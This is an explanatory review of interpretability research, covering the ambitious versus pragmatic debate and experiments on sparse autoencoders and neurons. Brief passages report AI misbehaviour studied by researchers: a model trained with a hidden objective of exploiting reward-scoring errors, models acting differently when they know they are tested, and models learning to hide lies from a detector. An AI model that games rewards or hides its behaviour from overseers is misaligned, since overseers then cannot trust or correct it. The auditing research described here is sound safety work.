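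A reader pointed out that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long been interested in whether the earth moved. Bau agreed and revised the text. This brings him closer to Nanda's team, which also wants curiosity to start from an important problem. But the team addresses its argument for changing direction to people who share its goals, and someone who mainly wants to understand thought has little reason to follow it.

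### The case that the ambitious goal is alive

A few days after the DeepMind announcement, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking only for himself. Gao compares understanding a model to using a debugger on a program. Programmers without one print a few values at a time and guess what is going on, and when they open the debugger they often discover several false assumptions at once. He also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on new kinds of AI if people know why it works, and that without this knowledge they can't tell when it is about to stop working.

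Nanda's team had complained that researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability can't tell whether they are making progress. Gao disagrees and describes two ways to measure it. For a single feature, researchers can write an explanation of when it becomes active, replace its real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and see whether the model still performs as well. For a circuit, a small part of the network that supposedly produces some behavior, they can disable everything outside it and see whether the behavior survives. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Ambitious interpretability can fail these tests in many ways, which counts in its favor on the first of the three questions.

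Gao also points to progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, containing over 1,500 channels in all. His team has since explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier work explained an existing one. Gao expects that the technique can be extended to existing models. His next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, so he is still far from interpreting the models that worry people. He concedes that full understanding might not be possible.

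The first commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked what "full understanding" meant. If it means that a person can answer any question about a model, it seems unattainable, because a model contains far more detail than anyone can hold in their head. Allowing plenty of time for each question doesn't help much, since the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. It could instead mean only that the answers are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods, but the commenter asked why work with that goal should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic.

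Gao's side may therefore have partly reframed its agenda too, by weakening its claim while keeping the old name. His tests reduce this worry because they commit him to something definite, whatever he calls it. But he acknowledges that he has no exact definition of full understanding.

Another commenter argued for the ambitious goal, even in a weaker form. If developers train a model until a lie detector stops going off, they may teach it to hide its lies. A better understanding of the model might let them find and correct the cause of the lying instead.

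### An attempt to combine the two

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which appeared later the same month, criticizes ambitious work as indirect and possibly impossible. It also criticizes pragmatic work for paying too little attention to how networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones. It proposes training an AI assistant to do the interpreting instead.

Developers first choose a task that an assistant could do well only by learning something important about another model's internal structure, such as predicting the effects of changing that model's activations. They train the assistant on a large amount of data and design it so that people can access what it has learned. In one such system, the Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder compresses the model's activations into a short list of concepts that people can read. A separate decoder must answer questions about the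 model's behavior using only this list.

Training rewards the assistant for understanding the model as completely as possible, which is supposed to provide the ambitious part. The pragmatic part is its answers, which people can often check. This would be an attractive compromise, but it changes the goal again. Ambitious researchers wanted people to understand the model, whereas here the assistant would understand it and people would learn some of that from its answers. The assistant might also learn to predict well from shortcuts, without complete understanding. The proposal says only that complete understanding should presumably emerge with enough data and a large enough assistant.

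This view also gives SAE-like methods a new purpose, to produce sparse lists of concepts that people can inspect, whether or not those lists solve superposition. SAE researchers could then accept that a dictionary doesn't contain the model's true concepts and still have a reason to build one.

### The dispute in 2026

By the end of 2025, pragmatic interpretability had its own entry in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a guide to the field. The entry gave newcomers a name for the new approach but did not settle which approach was better.

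Some work published in 2026 made the ambitious goal look harder to state. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses an alternative to its own view, that interpretability can be wholly pragmatic. It also warns that researchers who find a circuit often write as if it were the only one, when other circuits could produce the same behavior. A circuit might therefore pass Gao's tests without being the only correct explanation.

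*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is more hopeful. It describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, with no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description. But it expects a mathematical theory of how networks learn to help with both problems, by making the field's basic assumptions precise and explaining how mechanisms develop during training. If that happened, it would answer one of the pragmatists' main complaints, that ambitious researchers don't know what their measurements mean.

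In the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh criticizes the pragmatic approach, arguing that researchers can't pursue understanding and measurable results side by side because "the metric one eats the other". One example is tools that turn activations into written explanations. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and the explanation may describe thoughts the model never had. In yogesh's view, such tools fail both for understanding a model and for monitoring it.

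*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents the two approaches as opposed. It suggests that they might meet in the design of interpretable models, a practical change made for an ambitious reason. But it isn't clear whether such designs can lead to complete understanding, and the survey says they may instead become a third approach, in which engineers optimize for interpretability alongside other properties. It also notes that detailed analysis of the largest models takes a lot of resources and is sometimes intractable. A year after the DeepMind announcement, nobody had shown that the old goal was impossible or come close to reaching it on a leading model.

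### Honest learning or a hidden failure

Reframing is honest when researchers state their original goal, admit they didn't reach it, and explain why the new one is worth pursuing. It hides a failure when they use success at something else to avoid admitting that they missed the original goal. Changing goals after bad results isn't suspicious in itself, since people learn from results which goals are realistic.

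Nanda's team handled this well. It said which goal it was giving up, criticized its own work on SAEs, and described how it had measured progress badly. It also said it would welcome a complicated method from ambitious researchers if the method verifiably worked on an important task. The team had pursued reverse-engineering to make AGI safer, so it would have been strange to continue after finding a plan it thought would do that better.

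Reframing could hide a failure even if everyone involved is honest. Ambitious interpretability promised a way to check that a model has no hidden dangers, which other safety methods could not offer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as a central reason for seeking full understanding. Proxy tasks mostly test whether researchers can find or fix problems they already know to look for, so a team could succeed at many of them without learning whether it could rule out problems it hadn't thought of. Meanwhile, people might stop noticing that the original promise was unfulfilled, because the field would be producing useful results under nearly the same name. Researchers' freedom to choose tasks late and switch methods makes this more likely, since they will nearly always have some success to report.

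The first reading better describes what the team wrote, but the second is a reasonable warning about what might happen to the field afterward. To guard against that, the team could say in advance which failures would make it doubt the pragmatic approach, such as no longer being able to tell whether a new model acts differently when tested. It could also keep reporting how much of a model's behavior nobody can explain, even when the task at hand doesn't require it.

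## What experiments on sparse autoencoders tested and found

The DeepMind team based its decisions about SAEs largely on experiments, and researchers have run many more since. These experiments test several different claims. For example, an SAE could classify prompts poorly but still identify a model's real concepts. It could also identify the wrong concepts but still help someone notice a problem in a dataset.

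In 2023, researchers at Anthropic got encouraging early results when they trained an SAE on a layer of 512 neurons. It produced more than 4,000 latents, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who didn't know which were which found the latents much easier to interpret than the neurons. But few people had checked whether SAEs did any practical job better than simpler tools.

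### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful. They wanted a task that other people cared about, that had clear right answers, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. For training, they took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless instructions from another. They added jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful requests. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that asked only how many words a dangerous request contained.

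The training set had 4,046 examples, and the validation set had 1,014 similar ones. A further 3,850 examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless edits that were not in the training data, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. A probe that had only learned to recognize particular jailbreaks would do badly on these.

The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

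A probe that used only one SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had predicted it would do better.

Retraining the SAEs on chats closed only about half the gap, whether the team fine-tuned the old SAEs or started from scratch, so a lack of chat data seemed to explain only part of it. The team also tried resetting some latents and adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data, but neither made a significant difference. Smith and colleagues found this curious and suspected that their setup might be too noisy to show small improvements.

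The researchers also tested whether the SAE had lost information by training a linear probe on its reconstruction of the activations instead of on the activations themselves. With the original SAE, the probe's score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The probe could use any number of latents, so the drop can't be due to harmful intent being spread over many of them. The reconstruction was missing some of the information that the ordinary probe relied on.

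The SAE may also have represented accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones. If so, restricting a probe to a few latents would not necessarily favor the meaningful patterns. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were partly right.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the team had used them to find and remove some accidental patterns in the training data, which also helped the linear probe. Other groups' results were mixed but mostly favored linear probes too. Apollo Research, a safety organization, found that linear probes were better at detecting deception. Researchers at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs at detecting misuse of biology when they took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Taking the highest value didn't help much in the DeepMind experiment, perhaps because Gemma gathers information about harmful intent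 at the end of the user's message.

### Probing on 113 datasets

Harmful intent might be an unrepresentative concept to test. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 datasets. The tasks included recognizing front-page headlines, basketball players, and cases where one statement follows from another. The experiments mainly used Gemma 2 9B, and the central ones were repeated on Llama 3.1 8B.

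They asked whether SAEs would help someone who already had several good methods. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of ordinary probe, including a linear one and a small neural network. They picked whichever did best on validation examples and recorded its score on separate test examples. Then they repeated the process with SAE probes among the options.

Suppose the best ordinary probe scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 in the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Someone choosing between them based on validation scores would pick the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test. Choosing by test score would avoid this mistake, but nobody has test scores when choosing a method for real use.

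With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better under harder conditions, where a dictionary of sensible concepts could make up for poor data. They tried as few as two training examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. In these conditions SAEs won selection on as many as 40 datasets, but adding them still brought no average improvement. (For the flipped labels, they compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe, since the validation labels were wrong too.)

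SAE probes also often generalized worse on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples. To find out why, Kantamneni and colleagues looked at a probe for the phrase "living room" that had to work in other languages. Its eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent that another language model judged most relevant raised the test score by 0.024, and by 0.052 on a different task. A third probe, which identified politicians, seemed to need all eight latents, so irrelevant latents explain only some of the failures.

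This study covers far more concepts than the DeepMind one, but the two are not independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team worked on both, and the main results of both came from SAEs that DeepMind had trained on Gemma 2. If those SAEs were unusually poor, both comparisons would make SAEs look worse than they are. The repeat on Llama, with SAEs from another group, makes that less likely.

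SAEs have outperformed other methods in some comparisons. In one experiment, they were better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, when there was little labeled data. Smith and colleagues thought that SAEs would easily capture such a simple concept, and that a method that was a big step forward should have more successes like this.

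### Steering a model with latents

Researchers can also use an SAE to change what a model does. They run the model, set one latent to a high value, and pass the altered activations on to the next layer. If the latent stands for baseball, the model should start mentioning baseball.

Wu and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a benchmark called AxBench. Each method has to make a model bring a given concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Another model then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction, and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

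score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. A fluent poem that follows the instructions but never mentions baseball would get 0, even though its ratings average 1.33. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2. SAEs did worse than several simple methods, and putting the concept in the prompt worked much better than any of them.

Several later papers argued that Wu and colleagues had chosen the wrong latents. A latent that activates when the model reads about baseball won't necessarily make the model write about baseball. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad and colleagues (2025) scored latents by their effect on the model's output and dropped those with little effect. This nearly tripled the SAE score that Wu and colleagues had reported. SAEs then beat all the other activation-based methods at one layer of the model and reached 90.7% of the best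 method's score at another. Some of this gain didn't come from dropping latents, because Arad and colleagues beat the original scores even when they repeated the experiment with all the latents kept.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a different way of selecting latents that also improved steering on all three models tested. The relative gain fell as model size increased from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, so the benefit might shrink further on bigger models.

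*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) is the most recent of these replies. Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents with the tags users had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on topics from cooking to physics. A latent that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" would get that label. They kept up to 50 of the best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all latents. Steering with SAEs then worked almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. The pipeline also worked at a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to develop it.

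They concede that SAEs still fall short of prompting. They think the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models specifically to follow instructions, but they accept that it matters for most practical purposes.

These papers weaken the original finding about SAEs and trained steering methods. But someone who steers a model usually starts with a concept and needs a latent for it. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, so they showed that some latents steer well, but not how often an SAE has a good latent for a chosen concept. Their method also needs labeled examples, and much of the original appeal of SAEs was that SAEs didn't need them.

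### Whether latents are the model's true concepts

None of these tests shows directly whether an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. If a model has one correct list of basic concepts, SAEs of different sizes should find the same concepts, though some may be less complete. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and found that some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. They also trained another SAE on the directions in the larger SAE's dictionary, which often split a latent into simpler parts, such as "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so the larger dictionary was not a list of basic concepts either.

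The dictionary also depends on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs identical except for the seed shared only about 30% of their latents. If two dictionaries differ, at most one can be the correct list of features, though both might be useful.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, which makes it hard to tell whether an SAE has found them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues avoided this problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by using synthetic data. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They also gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody would know in practice.

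When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. It activates the same number of latents for every input, and Korznikov and colleagues think this rule left fewer ways for training to reach a wrong solution.

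They then made some features much more common than others, as is probably the case in real models. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other three designs recovered the 7–9% already mentioned. Each of the four accounted for about 71% of the variation, but the features they found were almost all among the most common. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. This could matter for safety if the features people most need to find are rare.

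TopK's success shows that an SAE can recover the true features in at least an easy case. The artificial features also occurred independently of each other, unlike concepts in real text. Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic data to be harder, and they got a similar ranking on another synthetic benchmark that includes related features.

For real models, the researchers compared trained SAEs with three versions that could learn very little. In one, the dictionary's directions stayed at random values during training, and in another, they could move only slightly from their random starting points. In the third, fixed random values determined which inputs activated each latent most strongly. The results below are for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The editing test measures whether changing latents can switch a model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan without changing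 its answer that Parisians speak French.

| Version | Variation explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random activation patterns | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could use a description of a latent to predict when it was active, and the baselines scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs. If a nearly random dictionary can do this well, a good score on these tests is poor evidence that an SAE has learned real concepts. With tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

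But the paper's main comparison uses whichever restricted version did best on each test. The version with random directions came closest to the trained SAE at probing but did badly at editing facts, and the one that stayed near its random start did the reverse. No restricted version in the table matched the trained SAE on every test. In 30 comparisons across models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction every time, at one-latent probing 21 times and at editing 20 times. Each comparison used only three training runs, so a difference that wasn't significant could still be real.

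The version that stayed near its random start could also learn more than its name suggests. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can turn until its similarity to that feature is 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a dictionary has almost no chance of containing an arbitrary feature exactly, but it could contain many rough approximations. When they raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to such a feature, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. The drops are small, so the objection weakens their result but does not overturn it.

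On real activations, TopK no longer stood out, and its restricted versions again did nearly as well as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the whole approach.

### Whether anyone needs a learned dictionary

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret, a belief that several groups challenged in 2026. These neurons are in a language model's MLP layers, which alternate with its attention layers. Each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed direction by it, and adds the result to the model's activations.

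*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, compared circuits built from neurons with circuits built from SAE latents. It found that the neuron circuits were as sparse as the SAE circuits, meaning they needed about as many parts to reproduce the same behavior. They would have needed many more if each neuron mixed too many unrelated functions. Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs partly because they looked at the combined output of an MLP layer, which mixes the contributions of different neurons, instead of at the neurons themselves.

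In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a broader argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped collect the original evidence for superposition in the image model InceptionV1, including a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both.

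Cammarata blames InceptionV1's design for most of the difficulty in interpreting its neurons. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under the superposition hypothesis, neurons in smaller networks should each represent more unrelated concepts, but in his smaller networks they represented broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car.

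For language models, he offers a preliminary estimate from Qwen3-32B, an open model. Neurons can take positive or negative values, and he counts each sign separately. About 90% have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Many neurons also gain related functions during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

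In 2023, researchers at OpenAI, where Cammarata had started the project, could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure. This figure isn't directly comparable to Cammarata's estimate, because the models, tools and standards have all changed. Cammarata acknowledges that his estimate depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single function.

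The main weakness of his argument is that an imaginative researcher can find something in common between most pairs of things. A shared V shape is therefore convincing only if it also predicts how the neuron will respond to new images. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts, a Stanford researcher who worked on AxBench, called the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

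In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did test predictions. They used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text rarely resembles text that activates a specialized neuron.

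In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. They could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or parts of words). These results make it less likely that the descriptions were merely invented after the fact, though Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

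They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that someone studying a neuron can mostly ignore its weak and confusing activations. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that the figure came from a single model and repeated the measurement on 23 other models or variants, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For the same 2.9% rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons at each step and the largest needed 21.5%, compared with 7.8% in the original study. The share falls as models grow, but the number of neurons rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Anyone following a whole computation has to keep track of all of them, even if each one is easy to describe.

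In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers in an Anthropic fellowship program, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They used the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one neuron responds both to a prompt about a password-cracking tool and to one about the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model toward the word "John".

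Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact.

The 1% figure can't be compared directly with Cammarata's. The "John" neuron has two unrelated triggers but only one effect, so whether it has a single function depends on whether a researcher counts triggers or effects. Earlier studies mostly looked at triggers, which may partly explain why neurons seemed so confusing. This neuron could be very helpful to someone who wants to know why the model wrote "John", but someone using it to detect discussions of the Bible would also flag text about passwords.

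*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful for steering models and detecting harmful text. The selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. SAEs had also fallen short of such classifiers, but using neurons requires no additional training.

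If these findings hold up, they are evidence against the claim that people need a learned dictionary to study a network. They don't show that the dictionary's entries are wrong, because an SAE could find a real concept that the model spreads over several neurons, even if each neuron also has a sensible description.

### Finding problems nobody was looking for

A probe can find only what someone has thought to label, so it can't replace an SAE in an open-ended search. Demand for such searches has grown. Jack Lindsey writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that his team now spends much more of its time investigating why models misbehave. The answer often depends on what a model was thinking when it acted, which the investigators don't know in advance.

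The DeepMind team had one clear success of this kind. While comparing the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, Smith and colleagues noticed one that seemed to respond to question marks. They looked at the data and found that the harmless set contained questions while the harmful prompts were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by checking for a question mark. The team corrected this and other formatting differences, and doubted it would have noticed the problem from linear probes alone.

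Even an SAE from a different model can be useful here, because the fault is in the data. Researchers could use the existing Gemma 2 SAEs to check a dataset before they train something on a much larger model.

Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find problems in datasets. In one dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single latent was about as accurate as the official labels, because so many of the labels were wrong. But they found similar problems without SAEs. For example, they ran a linear probe over a large collection of ordinary text and read the passages that activated it most. If the probe had learned to detect question marks, those passages would be full of questions. The DeepMind team accepted that this method might have worked for them too, so their success with an SAE shows that SAEs can speed up a search, but not that they are necessary for it.

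In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set a harder problem. They trained a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. Their techniques included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behavior, and searches of the training data.

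The DeepMind team counted this among the more promising uses of SAEs. The teams were looking for something they couldn't have labeled beforehand, so the game tests discovery much more directly than a classification task does. But only four teams took part, and each could combine methods, so nobody can tell how much the SAEs contributed. Marks later mentioned semantic search as a good alternative, and it takes far less compute.

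Neurons may offer another alternative. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to help an auditor find hidden behaviors. Like Marks and colleagues, they tested this on models with planted faults. Searching such a model is easier than checking a new one, because investigators already know there is something to find.

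### How reliable the benchmarks are

Many of these arguments depend on small differences between scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. It checked whether scores stay the same when nothing has changed and whether they rise when an SAE is actually better.

For the first check, he ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. He calculated that when two SAEs are each tested once, their scores must differ by more than 3.93 times the standard deviation of those five scores before the difference is probably real.

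| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Removing a spurious correlation, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

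The last two tests had worse problems than noise. In the first, researchers deliberately train a biased probe, for example on data where every doctor is a man, and then measure how much of the bias disappears when they delete the latents associated with gender. In the second, they delete the latents that matter most for recognizing one category, such as a profession, and check that probes for the other categories still work. When Chanin tracked SAEs through training, scores on both tests fell as training went on, at least when the test deleted many latents. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

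Like Korznikov and colleagues, Chanin used artificial data with known features. He built a perfect SAE from the true features, and the spurious-correlation test ranked it below 11 of the 35 SAEs he had trained. He recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

Probing was more reliable, and its scores generally rose with the share of true features an SAE had captured. But nearly every trained SAE could detect single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though their dictionaries' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can therefore identify a bad SAE but is poor at distinguishing a good one from an excellent one.

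SAE researchers mostly compare new designs that differ only slightly. To imitate this, Chanin trained four close variants of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction, which Korznikov and colleagues had shown to be a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the true features. On many of the remaining measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. A researcher who ran such a test once could easily report a lucky result as an improvement, or discard a real improvement.

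Smith and colleagues had noticed another way a benchmark can mislead. Researchers usually rate an SAE's interpretability by averaging over its latents. An SAE could therefore score very well if thousands of its latents each responded to one particular pair of words, even if a few incomprehensible latents were always active and did nearly all the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each latent by how often it is active.

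The most reliable test in Chanin's audit uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, so their finding about probing is relatively secure. Korznikov and colleagues used the version with five datasets. On that test, they found a gap of 0.03 between trained SAEs and restricted, nearly random ones, which is less than the 0.035 needed to tell a single pair of runs apart. They averaged over three training runs, which reduces the noise, but the test is still too noisy to establish that two SAEs are equally good. Their gap in interpretability was also 0.03, almost twice the threshold for that test. If the noise in their experiment was similar to what Chanin measured, the trained SAEs were a little more interpretable than the restricted ones.

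Chanin did not examine AxBench, but Arad and colleagues suspected that using an outside language model as the judge had made its scores unstable. Chanin's own audit is limited because he ran most of it on SAEs for a single model, Gemma 2 2B. A test that ranks SAEs correctly on artificial data might also rank them wrongly on a real language model, where nobody can check the ranking.

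## Which outcome fits sparse autoencoders

Researchers have made at least five claims for SAEs, and the evidence is much worse for some of them than for others:

- SAEs recover the one true set of concepts that a model uses.
- They break a model's activations down completely, leaving out nothing important.
- Their latents beat simple baselines on practical tasks.
- They help people find things nobody was looking for.
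- Individual neurons mix too many concepts to interpret, so researchers need a learned dictionary.

The claim about neurons describes networks, not SAEs, but it supplied much of the reason for building SAEs in the first place.

### True concepts and complete decompositions

If a model has one true set of concepts, SAEs that recover it should learn nearly the same dictionary every time. But changing the random seed or the dictionary size changes many of the latents. This is enough to reject the claim that the SAEs tested so far recover such a set.

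Even two SAEs with identical dictionaries can decompose the same activations differently. In the toy example with cooking, French and law, the activations (3, 4) could mean law at strength 5, or cooking at 3 and French at 4. If an SAE may use two latents at once, both decompositions reconstruct the activations perfectly. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that some dictionaries always allow this. For any encoder that uses all the latents in such a dictionary, another encoder is just as accurate but activates different latents on some inputs.

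They also give conditions under which the ambiguity nearly disappears. Roughly, for any two inputs from the data, the latents active in either one must have directions that are close to perpendicular, and no two latents may always appear together. The toy dictionary fails the first condition because the law direction overlaps heavily with the other two. Nelson and colleagues used this analysis to design a modified SAE, which was more stable across training runs than a standard TopK SAE and had a lower reconstruction error.

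This work could eventually reopen the claim about true concepts, but stability alone wouldn't establish it. Nelson and colleagues describe agreement between training runs as a prerequisite for finding the true concepts. Two SAEs could agree perfectly and both be wrong, just as two copies of the toy SAE would both label the French cookbook a law text. And if models have no single true set of concepts, which Smith and colleagues thought possible, better training won't find one.

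SAEs leave some error, which counts against the claim of complete decomposition. Some of this error could be harmless interference between overlapping concepts. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes in a footnote that larger SAEs capture new concepts that were part of the smaller ones' error, so some of the error consists of missed concepts. An optimist could take this as a reason to build bigger SAEs. The DeepMind team saw no sign that the error would go away, but a trend over a few years can't rule that out.

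Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from complete decomposition too. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team's main focus had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that over the past year it had turned toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more reasoning that doesn't appear in their output, so people can catch fewer problems by reading it. Another was a growing number of real incidents to investigate. Both would be good reasons to change focus even if complete decomposition were possible, so they aren't evidence that it is impossible.

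### Baselines and neurons

The claim that latents beat simple baselines is not true in general. Linear probes usually did at least as well at detecting concepts, and prompting remained the best way to make a model mention one. But SAEs sometimes do better, as in the regular-expressions case. Nanda and colleagues also mention a study in which SAEs seemed better for building classifiers of personal information, though they did worse when all the data was in English. Steering with SAEs also improved much once researchers chose latents by their effect on the output. Supporters can therefore still claim that SAEs are the best tool for a particular job, but they have to show it for each job.

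In one of the failures, SAEs did no better than the simple steering direction that Anthropic's researchers used to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 act less as if it were being tested. The DeepMind team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that while working on SAEs it would certainly have predicted that they would make this kind of steering easier. Nobody recorded that prediction at the time, but the admission is more believable because it goes against the team's earlier hopes.

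The claim about neurons has lost much of its support since then. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic's researchers rated how interpretable a small model's neurons were in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. For their 2026 study, Tigges and colleagues named three findings that would have shown neurons to be a hopeless unit of study: that neurons had no identifiable role, that they responded strongly to inputs too varied for any short description, or that their activations were impossible to predict. But most neurons in the model they examined passed all three tests, at least when strongly active. The sparse neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues had found earlier that year are also evidence against the claim.

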